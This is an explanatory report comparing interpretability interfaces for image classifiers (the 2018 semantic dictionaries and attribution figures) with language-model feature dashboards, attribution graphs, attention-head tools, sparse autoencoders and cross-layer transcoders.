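# From image-classifier explanation interfaces to language-model feature browsers and attribution graphs

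## Image classifiers, language models and what links their interfaces

An explanation interface is an interactive display that shows which parts of a neural network responded to an input and how much each contributed to the output. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) designed a set of these displays for an image classifier, a network that assigns a photograph to a category such as "Labrador retriever". In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built one for language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. Their display draws the steps between a prompt and the model's next word as a graph that a researcher can click through.

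The two papers have two authors in common, and their tools are similar in places. To judge how much of what the designers learned from images also held for text, readers need some knowledge of how the two kinds of network are structured, because an interface can only display what the network calculates.

### Neurons, layers, activations and gradients

A neural network is a long calculation made of small, similar steps, the smallest of which is the neuron. A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function. One common function, called ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With ReLU, the neuron's activation is a = ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b the constant. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activation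 changes with every input and measures how strongly the neuron responded.

Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on numbers that earlier layers produced. The input and output layers of an image classifier are easy to understand because the input is the red, green and blue values of every pixel and the output is a probability for each category. The hidden layers in between are harder to understand. No one assigns their neurons a role, so researchers have to work out what each neuron does.

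The other important quantity is the gradient, the rate at which one number in the network changes when another changes slightly. Suppose that raising a neuron's activation by 0.01 raises the network's score for "Labrador retriever" by 0.02. The gradient is then 2. Software can compute the gradients for every neuron in a single backward sweep from the output to the input, which takes little computation. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, while explanation interfaces use them to estimate how much each neuron contributes to a score. If the neuron's activation on this photograph is 3, the simplest estimate of its contribution is 3 × 2 = 6. Olah and colleagues used this estimate, activation times gradient, in all their interfaces. It assumes that the score changes in a straight line as the activation changes, but the gradient measured at an activation of 3 may be different at activations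 between 0 and 3.

### Two layouts of activations

Olah and colleagues chose GoogLeNet, a classifier with 1,000 output categories, because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. Like other networks for computer vision, it runs the same detectors at every position in the image. The activations of one hidden layer therefore form a three-dimensional block, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the detector, or channel.

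Each cell of the block is the activation of one neuron, which is one detector at one position. A slice that keeps the channel fixed maps where in the photograph that detector responded. A slice that keeps the position fixed lists everything the layer detected there. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones to shapes and parts of objects. A layer has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons, too many to inspect one at a time. But because the position axes line up with the photograph, an interface can lay any slice over it, and a viewer can see at once, for example, that a detector responded to the dog's floppy ear but not to the grass.

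Current language models are mostly transformers, and a transformer has no such block. It has a row of columns. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special marks. Ameisen and colleagues use the example of a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Each token in that prompt has a position, and at each position the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts out as a representation of the token alone. Every layer then adds to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the arithmetic for one position is:

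stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information between positions. For each position, it calculates weights over that position and the ones before it, and brings in information from them in those proportions. In the acronym example, the model produces "DAG" at the end of the prompt, so attention has to move information about "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" there from those words' positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a set of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

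| | Image classifier (GoogLeNet) | Transformer language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixels of one image | Tokens of one prompt |
| Position | Two axes, across and down | One axis, the order of the text |
| Items at each position | Channels | MLP neurons or learned features |
| Exchange between positions | Fixed windows over neighbouring positions | Attention, with weights that depend on the prompt |
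| Link between layers | Each layer works on the output of the previous one | Each layer adds to the residual stream |
| Output | One set of category scores per image | Scores for the next token |

The residual stream makes causes easier to trace because it is the sum of the outputs of all previous layers, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and a sum can be split into its terms. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses this property to split what reaches a later unit into separate amounts from earlier units, attention heads, token representations and constants. GoogLeNet has no such direct route between distant layers, because every influence has to pass through the layers in between. Olah and colleagues therefore had most confidence in attribution between adjacent layers.

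For most purposes, token position in a language model corresponds to image position in an image classifier. A channel in GoogLeNet is computed at every position in the image, and an MLP neuron is computed at every token, as are the learned features that recent tools display instead of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues treat one feature at one token position as a single node in their graphs, which corresponds exactly to one cell in the image network's block of activations. In the 2018 interface, hovering over a channel shows a heatmap of its activations on the photograph. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues shade each token from white to orange according to how strongly a feature responds there.

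The match is looser than the table suggests. A token position may not correspond to visible text. The acronym prompt, for example, contains a special "Caps Lock" token that marks the capitals to come. Attention is a bigger difference. GoogLeNet combines neighbouring positions in the same way for every photograph, whereas a transformer computes which positions to draw on for each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues record the attention pattern from the original run and hold it fixed, so their graphs show what information moved between positions but don't explain why the model moved it.

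Explanations of language models are also harder to show visually. A reader can take in a heatmap over a photograph at a glance but has to read a shaded passage, and reading twenty of them takes a while. Showing what a unit detects is harder still. A picture can show a floppy ear, but one feature in the acronym example responds to being inside an acronym, which is hard to draw. Olah and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty. They argued that images are the natural symbols for what a vision network learns, and that audio clips would probably be the natural symbols for a network trained on sound. By the same reasoning, the natural symbols for a language model would be samples of text.

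Photographs can sometimes illustrate language-model features too. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model that Templeton and colleagues studied, accepts images as well as text, and some of its features respond to both. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on photographs of the bridge, although the researchers extracted their features from text alone. Such a photograph still doesn't depict the prompt, which is a string of words.

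### Descent or resemblance

This line of work consists of seven publications. *Feature Visualization* (2017), *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), *Activation Atlas* (2019) and *OpenAI Microscope* (2020) deal with image networks, and three later publications from Anthropic deal with language models. In the first of these, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted features from a one-layer transformer and put a browser for them online. *Scaling Monosemanticity* followed in 2024 and *Circuit Tracing* in 2025. In a blog post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) trace the image work to DeepDream, a program that grew out of attempts in 2015 to visualize how networks process images and became popular for its psychedelic pictures.

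Shared authorship is the best evidence that the later tools descend from the earlier ones, since the order of their dates does not establish it. Chris Olah and Shan Carter co-wrote the 2018 article (seven authors), *Circuit Tracing* (27 authors) and both Anthropic papers in between.

The overlap in authors is smaller than the shared names suggest. According to the 2018 article's list of contributions, Arvind Satyanarayan created most of the final interfaces, with extensive design input from Carter. Olah generalized demonstrations that Alexander Mordvintsev began in 2015 and added attribution to them. Satyanarayan and Mordvintsev are not authors of the 2025 paper, and Olah and Carter are not among its eight core contributors.

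The later authors explicitly credit earlier work mostly for research problems and methods. Ameisen and colleagues start from work that found circuits, which are sets of connected units that together carry out a step of the computation, in vision models. They credit a paper led by Olah with originally defining a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them. They cite *Scaling Monosemanticity* for the panels that describe individual features, but their discussion of related work covers ways to find features and circuits, not ways to display them.

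Templeton and colleagues sort their related work under six headings, from the theory of superposition (the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons) to safety-relevant features. None of the six is about interfaces. Vision comes up when they note that sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods behind their features, began as a model of how biological neurons might encode natural images.

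At least one problem visibly carried over from vision models to language models. In 2018, Olah and colleagues warned of "poly-semantic" neurons that respond to a mixture of ideas, such as cats and cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity*, describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, alongside a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

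The evidence for a link between the interfaces themselves is circumstantial. Both tools show more detail when a user hovers over an item, but so does almost any interactive chart. Olah and colleagues wanted to keep the amount of information "human-scale", and Ameisen and colleagues want interfaces that manage "cognitive load". This concern probably carried over through shared authors, but ordinary good practice in data visualization would have produced it anyway. It seems fair to regard the language-model tools as a later stage of the same research programme, but rash to assume that any particular button or panel comes from the 2018 work.

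### When a design lesson counts as transferred

Where designers got the idea for a design does not determine whether it works on a language model. Olah and colleagues demonstrated their abstractions on one image classifier and wrote that the same abstractions could apply to networks in other domains, a claim anyone can check.

Judging whether a lesson from image classifiers holds for language models requires separating a design choice from its purpose. A lesson *transferred* if the same choice serves the same purpose on language models and works there. It *changed* if designers now achieve the same purpose by other means. It *broke* if people tried the choice on language models, or took it for granted, and it failed. Saying that a choice works requires evidence that the display is right about the model, such as an experiment in which altering a unit has the effect that the display led the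 researcher to expect. The tool's popularity is not enough. This report does not judge choices that nobody has tried on a language model.

The 2018 practice of pairing each neuron with a picture of what it detects has only partly carried over to language models. Its purpose was to make a neuron's activity understandable. Olah and Satyanarayan explain that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" means little even to an expert, whereas "the floppy ear detector fired" means something to anyone. Language-model tools keep that purpose but use samples of text instead of pictures. The practice also assumed that a neuron has a fairly consistent meaning from one input to the next, and the neuron that responds to citations, HTTP requests and Korean is evidence that this assumption failed. Ameisen and colleagues still expect that graphs made of raw neurons would yield plenty of interesting insights.

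## The 2018 grammar for building explanation interfaces

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* paired neurons with pictures, among other combinations. It argued more broadly that designers can assemble explanation interfaces from a small set of interchangeable parts, and that a simple grammar describes how the parts fit together. The grammar also lets people see where two interfaces differ, even if one explains a photograph of a dog and the other a line of text.

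### Why separate methods made poor interfaces

In 2018, the expertise needed to build a good interface was split between two research communities. Machine-learning researchers had developed feature visualization, attribution and dimensionality reduction (ways of compressing many numbers into a few), but mostly studied each method on its own and neglected the interfaces people would use. Researchers in human-computer interaction were building rich interfaces for neural networks, but Olah and colleagues thought this work had not yet engaged deeply with these methods.

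Combining a picture of what a channel detects with attribution can show a viewer that a floppy-ear detector raised the score for "Labrador retriever". The picture alone doesn't show whether the channel affected the output. Attribution alone can show that the channel raised the score, but this means little to a viewer who doesn't know what the channel detects. Olah and colleagues point out that researchers could in principle have calculated attributions between hidden layers without any pictures, but it would have been unclear what the results meant.

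Their main example of an impoverished interface was the saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to a classification. They doubted that pixels were the right thing to highlight, because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, changes in brightness or contrast can alter it, and single pixels are far removed from concepts such as "dog". They also objected that a saliency map covers only one category at a time and doesn't let the viewer examine a point more closely.

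### Content, style, substrate and operations

Olah and colleagues define an interface as a union of elements. An element is one component of the display, such as a row of icons or a heatmap, and the grammar describes it with four slots:

- Content is the quantity on display, such as activations or attribution.
- Style of presentation is the form it takes, which may be feature visualization or a conventional chart.
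- Substrate is the layer or layers that the content comes from, together with the units into which the designer has divided them.
- Operations transform the content, for example by filtering it or projecting it onto another substrate.

The substrate is the least familiar of these. A designer can divide GoogLeNet's block of activations by position, by channel or into single neurons, or use matrix factorization to calculate groups that suit one photograph. Dividing by position preserves where the network detected something but mixes all the detectors together, while dividing by channel separates the detectors but loses the positions. Single neurons preserve both, but there are tens of thousands of them. Olah and colleagues therefore treat how to divide the activations as a separate design decision.

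"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" acknowledges that all this could be written as a formal grammar, but draws it instead as a grid of layers and ways of dividing them. Contents and styles appear on the grid as points and connections, though a table can hold the same information.

### Three interfaces in the grammar

| Element | Content | Style | Substrate | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
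| Saliency map | Attribution | Heatmap over the photograph | Pixels of the input layer | Filter to one category |
| Semantic dictionary | Activations | Feature visualization | Neurons of a hidden layer | Sort by activation |
| Two-class figure: icons | Attribution | Feature visualization | Channels of layer mixed4d | Filter by attribution to two categories |
| Two-class figure: detail on hover | Activations | Heatmap over the photograph | Positions within one channel of mixed4d | Select one channel |

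A saliency map needs only one element. Software calculates how much each pixel contributed to one category, such as "Labrador retriever", and colours the photograph accordingly.

A semantic dictionary pairs each neuron's activation with a picture of what that neuron detects. At one position in the photograph, a layer with C channels produces C activations, a₁ to a_C, and each channel k has a picture P_k that software synthesized in advance. The dictionary for that position is the list of pairs (a_k, P_k), sorted from largest activation to smallest. On the dog's head, it might begin with a floppy ear, followed by a snout and fur. The pictures stay the same for every photograph, and only the activations and their order change.

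Olah and colleagues chose pictures over words because words lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths, degrees of droopiness and surroundings. Labeling them all "floppy ear" would make them look identical. Some familiar sights have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A designer can build a semantic dictionary from any set of directions in a layer's activations, not just from neurons, so the definition could later include the learned features of language models.

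The article's opening figure combines the methods to help a viewer compare two possible classifications of the same image. In the version that Olah and Satyanarayan's blog post shows, the photograph contains a puppy and a kitten, and the categories are "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". The figure takes three steps to build:

1. Divide mixed4d, one of GoogLeNet's hidden layers, into channels and represent each by its synthesized picture.
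2. Calculate how much each channel contributed to each category, and keep the channels that matter most to the comparison.
3. When the viewer hovers over a channel, show a heatmap of where in the photograph it was active.

The blog's version also prints a "net evidence" score beside each picture, presumably the difference between the channel's contributions to the two categories. The score shows which channels favoured the dog and which favoured the cat.

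Writing the figure out this way shows that the saliency map and the hover heatmap contain different information, which is easy to overlook on screen because both are coloured overlays on a photograph. If the ear is bright in the saliency map, its pixels raised the score for the category, whereas if it is bright in the hover heatmap, the detector responded there. The heatmap alone doesn't show how that response affected the score.

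Designers can also use the grammar to find new designs by changing one slot and keeping the rest. For example, if the substrate of a saliency map changes from pixels to positions in a hidden layer, the map shows whether a floppy ear detected at a position was important, rather than whether a pixel's colour was important. Removing the filter and compressing the attributions to all 1,000 categories into colours gives a single map covering every category. Olah and colleagues built an interface with both changes, in which hovering over a position lists the categories it most supports.

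### Three goals that compete

Olah and colleagues wanted their interfaces to show what the network detects and how its understanding develops, while keeping the amount of information small enough for a person to take in. The semantic dictionary serves the first aim, and placing dictionaries for several layers side by side also shows development. But each added layer gives the reader more to read, and the authors estimate that a person would need hours to understand all the channels that slightly influence the output.

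The two-class figure is compact because it covers one layer and shows only the channels relevant to the comparison. It doesn't show how earlier layers produced those activations. In another of the article's interfaces, clicking a channel shows which channels in lower layers contributed most to it and which channels in higher layers it most supported.

The evidence for these designs consists of worked examples on GoogLeNet. The article reports no user study, so it doesn't establish that people who use the interfaces understand the network better. The grammar also has no way to represent how much a viewer should trust an element, so an interface can follow the grammar and still misrepresent the network. The article discusses this problem separately.

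### The extensions they foresaw

Olah and colleagues did not intend their list of building blocks to be complete, and they proposed three additions. One was to make training examples a substrate. In 2017, Koh and Liang had suggested a way to estimate how much individual training examples influence a model's output. An interface could apply this idea to hidden layers and show which training photographs did most to make the floppy-ear detectors fire, or to make those detectors support "Labrador retriever".

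Another proposal was to include the network's parameters, its weights and constants, in the interface so that people could act on the network as well as look at it. People could then give feedback on how the network reached a decision, and training could reward it for being right for the right reasons. The paper warned that training a network to look good in an interface may improve only how it looks there.

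They also wanted interfaces for comparing models, for example at different stages of training or before and after adapting a network to a new task. This is difficult because two networks have no common list of units, so a designer first has to find out which neurons in one correspond to which in the other.

Language-model tools do let people act on networks, mostly by changing activations while the model runs rather than its parameters. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for attribution graphs, lets a researcher set learned features to chosen values and observe how the output changes. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring the internals of language models, lets users steer models in a similar way.

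### A feature dashboard in the same terms

The claim that the 2018 abstractions apply to networks in other domains is hard to refute if designers may add new entries to every slot, because the grammar can then describe almost any display. A more informative test is to describe language-model interfaces in the grammar and count how many slots use the 2018 entries or close variants of them.

One Neuronpedia dashboard describes a feature for the word "dashboard". The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained on the residual stream after one of a language model's layers. Its strongest direct effect is to raise the score of the token "Dashboard" with a space before it by 2.17. The rest of the top ten are other spellings and fragments of the same word, down to "Dash" at 1.12. The tokens it suppresses most include "wine" and "bite", but these effects are at most 0.36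 and the words have no obvious connection, so readers probably learn little from that list.

The page also gives the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, as 0.003%. The dashboard was built from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens. If the density was measured on those prompts, the feature was active on about 90 tokens.

| Element | Content | Style | Substrate | Operations |
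|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard: text excerpts | Activations | Shaded text | One feature at every token of many texts | Sort and keep the strongest |
| Dashboard: promoted tokens | Direct effect on output scores | Two ranked lists | Tokens of the output layer | Keep both extremes |
| Dashboard: density | Activations | Percentage | One feature across a dataset | Count the active tokens |
| Graph: nodes | Activations | Labels that open dashboards | Features at token positions, in every layer | Prune and group |
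| Graph: edges | Attribution | Lines between nodes | Pairs of nodes | Prune |

The text excerpts fit the 2018 grammar easily. Their content is still activation, shown with shaded text instead of a heatmap. They also add dataset examples, as Olah and colleagues had hoped, but use them more simply, to show text on which the feature is active. The 2018 proposal was to estimate which training examples had caused a detector to respond as it does.

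The list of promoted tokens fits the grammar less well. It resembles attribution, but attribution in the 2018 sense is an estimate for one input, and this list is the same for every prompt because it depends only on the weights that connect the feature to the output. Including it in the grammar would require a new kind of content, although the 2018 paper's proposal to include parameters came close to providing one.

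A dashboard also differs from a semantic dictionary, which takes one input and lists the units that respond to it. The dashboard starts from one unit and lists inputs that activate it, so it serves the same purpose as a single picture in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues published a dashboard for each feature, along with a view of 25 texts that shows every feature active on each token. This view is a close counterpart of the 2018 dictionary.

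The two-class figure also has a close counterpart. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents an interface for a program that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a passage. The interface lists the features that most influenced the decision in each direction next to the text. Each feature has a card with an automatically generated description, its net contribution to the output score, and the number of times it appeared in human and AI training texts. The interface highlights the tokens on which the listed features fire, and hovering over a card hides the other features' highlights.

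The detector's interface follows all three steps of the 2018 figure. It shows meaningful units, filters them by their contribution to two classes, and shows their location on hover. It uses words instead of pictures, and learned features from four places in the model instead of the channels of one layer. The resemblance doesn't show that the designers copied the figure, or that the interface explains the detector correctly. The task also makes the 2018 design easier to apply, because choosing between "human" and "AI" is much more like classifying a photograph than choosing the next token from a whole vocabulary.

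### An attribution graph in the same terms

An attribution graph takes longer to describe in the 2018 grammar but needs few new entries. Hovering over a feature node shows what the feature responds to, so the nodes form a semantic dictionary for the prompt. The edges are attributions between units in different layers, which the 2018 interfaces already revealed one click at a time. Ameisen and colleagues put them all in one diagram. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the diagram is unreadable without filtering and grouping, which were useful but not essential for a photograph.

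Error nodes fit awkwardly into the 2018 grammar. When a designer divides a block of activations into neurons, the neurons add up to the whole block. Learned features only approximate the model's activations, and an error node represents the difference. That difference can influence later features, so it belongs in the graph, but it doesn't correspond to any one detector and has no incoming edges to explain it. Olah and colleagues accepted that any grouping loses information, but their grammar has no item to represent the loss.

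### Attention patterns have no slot

The 2018 interfaces show two kinds of content, activation, which belongs to a unit at a position, and attribution, which measures a contribution. An attention pattern is neither. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head calculates its own weights for every pair of a query position, which receives information, and a key position, which supplies it. GoogLeNet has no counterpart to these prompt-dependent weights, so the 2018 interfaces did not include them.

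The original attribution graphs took the attention weights as given, so they did not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which on some prompts is what a reader wants to know. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, followed by another that broke off after "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". The old graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which showed only that the model said "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally".

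Kamath and colleagues filled the gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The score is the number that a head calculates for a query and a key before a further formula turns the scores into weights. Leaving out normalization and the terms for constants and errors, it is:

score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of fᵢ(query) × fⱼ(key) × Mᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ(query) is the activation of feature i at the query, fⱼ(key) is the activation of feature j at the key, and Mᵢⱼ is a fixed number that depends on the head's weights and the directions of the two features. If the activations are 2 and 3 and Mᵢⱼ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The interface lists the largest contributions, with each pair's query and key features side by side. It also records how much each head contributed to each edge, so a reader can find the heads whose scores are worth inspecting.

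On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads responded to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from those heads' attention-score calculations. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead, which is good evidence that the display was accurate for that prompt. However, the method relies on sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so attributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear. It also explains the score for one pair of positions at a time, although the final weight depends on the scores of all the possible keys.

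Showing what a head does across many texts is harder still. On a 128-token excerpt, a feature has 128 activations, one per token, but a head has 8,256 attention weights, because each token can attend to itself and to every token before it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reduces these weights to one colour per token, based on the largest weight that the token gives to any key. Hovering over a token then shows which keys it attends to. The interface still offers an overview with detail on demand, but its substrate is now pairs of positions.

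Even a correct picture of those pairs can puzzle the reader. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". They traced this to an earlier head, which had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian nonprofit to the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which supports their guess that the head links a place to something that doesn't belong with it. They say they only partly understand this head, but the example shows that highlighting tokens is not always enough, because the explanation lay in features active at "a" that the visible text did not reveal.

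Designers have since shown attention both on separate pages and inside the graph. Neuronpedia now has more than 36,000 dashboards for attention heads in 37 models, alongside its feature dashboards (Lin and Chanin 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). A team at Fudan University trained sparse units to stand in for attention, just as transcoder features stand in for MLP neurons. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* displays these units in the graph as triangles among the circles for transcoder features. Attention thus becomes part of the substrate, with its own nodes and dashboards, but each triangle still needs an extra panel listing the pairs of query and key features that explain where the unit attends.

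## The unit on display: neurons, channels and learned features

### Units that came with the network

The 2018 interfaces used GoogLeNet's existing channels as their units, so the designers could synthesize a picture for each one without first training a second network to find the units. This approach depends on each channel having a meaning that one picture can convey. GoogLeNet's neurons seemed unusually good in this respect, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says the reason was still under investigation.

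Polysemantic neurons don't meet this condition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron can mislead the viewer of a semantic dictionary even if every number shown is correct. Suppose it responds to a car in a street scene and raises the score for "sports car". The dictionary shows the neuron's fixed picture, which may well look like a cat, so the viewer concludes that the network detected a cat and that this raised the score.

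The 2018 definition of a semantic dictionary allows units other than neurons, because it works with any basis of activations. The activations at one position form a point in a space with one dimension per channel. Each neuron is one axis of that space, but a designer can describe the same point along other directions. In a layer with two channels, for example, the reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second.

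Olah and colleagues used this freedom to get fewer units. They calculated a handful of groups for each photograph and had to start again for the next one. They also mentioned recent work on "globally" meaningful directions, which keep their meaning across inputs, and expected these to help people compare examples or models. Language-model researchers also looked for global directions, but they wanted many more of them than there are neurons because of a theory about why polysemantic neurons exist.

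### Three concepts in two numbers

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Anthropic researchers developed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In the Transformer Circuits Thread, their collection of interpretability papers, they describe it as a study of small models whose polysemanticity can be fully understood.

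Two numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose that a network has two neurons, whose activations may be negative, and must record whether a text contains an academic citation, an HTTP request or Korean. It can use three directions, spaced evenly around a circle:

- citation: (0.87, 0.5)
- HTTP request: (−0.87, 0.5)
- Korean: (0, −1)

The network computes a concept's value by multiplying each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that concept's direction, adding the products, and setting any negative sum to zero.

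| Text contains | Activations | Citation reading | HTTP reading | Korean reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTTP request | (−0.87, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Korean | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Citation and HTTP request | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second neuron has an activation of 0.5 for both citations and HTTP requests, so it looks polysemantic on its own, even though each of the three directions has a single meaning. The drawback of fitting in the extra concept is that two concepts weaken each other's readings when they occur together, and all three cancel out completely. The scheme therefore suits sparse concepts, meaning that few are present at once. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many more directions with much less overlap.

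### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, an interface should display the directions instead of the neurons, but nobody knows in advance what the directions are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from a large sample of activations. It first converts a list of activations x into feature activations f. In the notation that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use, this step is:

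f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

The second step rebuilds the original activations from the features:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Here the W's are matrices of weights and the b's are lists of constants. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature writes. In the basic version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all feature activations)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes the use of features. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity, but doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent.

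In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder that encodes and decodes along the three directions would represent a citation with one active feature and reconstruct (0.87, 0.5) exactly. If a citation and an HTTP request occurred together, both features would have an activation of 0.5, and the decoder would return (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). SAEs trained on real models also make reconstruction errors like this, which an interface has to represent in some way.

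Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained sets of features, called dictionaries, of 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. A rater scored how clearly each unit could be explained, without knowing which were neurons and which were features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, meaning the rater had a confident and specific hypothesis. The gap is very large, but the evidence comes from one rater and a very small model.

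Templeton and colleagues moved to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million for a user to browse.

### Why graphs use transcoders

An SAE describes what the activations contain at one place in the model. An attribution graph also has to show how features in one layer produce features in a later one through the MLPs in between. Because an MLP is nonlinear, the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active, so a single number on an edge can't describe it properly.

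A transcoder gets around this by learning to do the MLP's job. It reads the MLP's input and predicts its output through a set of sparse features. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues built, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, the equations are:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = sum over k = 1, …, ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

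Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, a(ℓ) the list of feature activations and ŷ(ℓ) the prediction of the MLP's real output, y(ℓ). JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training minimizes the squared error, summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features:

sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ × (sum over features of tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × aᵢ))

In the penalty, ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the vector containing all of feature i's decoder weights, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty approximates a count of the active features.

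Holding the attention patterns and a rescaling step fixed as well makes the remaining computation between two features linear. If an earlier feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to a later one, it adds 0.6 to the later feature's input, whatever else is active. The later feature's input is the sum of all such contributions, each of which can become an edge in the graph.

Letting features write to many layers also makes the graph shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in layer 1, and the average path length fell from 3.7 to 2.3. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it may not match what the model does. It hides the way Copenhagen and Denmark features activated each other in turn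 in the longer graph.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. The Haiku transcoder had nearly twice the error even though it used almost three times as many features per token.

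Ameisen and colleagues also ran the 18-layer model with all its MLPs replaced by the transcoder's predictions. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in half of the cases. The test was fairly hard, because they had selected prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, but it shows that the features cannot yet fully replace the neurons. The graphs compensate by adding the errors back in.

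### Features that are too narrow

Learned features are supposed to fix polysemanticity, but they can be too narrow. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides what looks like one concept among several narrower features. In the acronym example from *Circuit Tracing*, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, although only its first letter matters for writing the acronym.

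Absorption is a related problem that is harder to notice. A dictionary might have one feature for American cities and another for New York. A text about New York should activate both, but the sparsity penalty is higher for two active features than for one. Training can reduce the penalty by making the New York feature also contribute what the general feature would have contributed, so that the general one can stay off. This leaves a gap in the general feature, as in Ameisen and colleagues' example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. Someone looking at a dashboard full of examples about Chicago and Boston would have little reason to suspect the gap.

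To check for splitting, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for features that were active on all of them. If the model's dictionary had a general feature for saying "during", this search should have found it, but every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts. The features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew.

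This last finding matters because the same transcoders improved with size on other measures. Larger ones reconstructed the model better, and language models rated their features as more interpretable. A feature scores well on interpretability if its meaning is clear, which can be true of a very narrow feature. The scores don't measure whether the meaning is at the level of detail a reader needs. Smaller dictionaries would give broader features but capture less of the model's computation, so the researchers kept the large ones and merged related features by hand. They suspect that the solution is a hierarchical dictionary, in which "American city" and "New York" can coexist. Several groups have proposed building one with "Matryoshka" autoencoders, named after the nested dolls.

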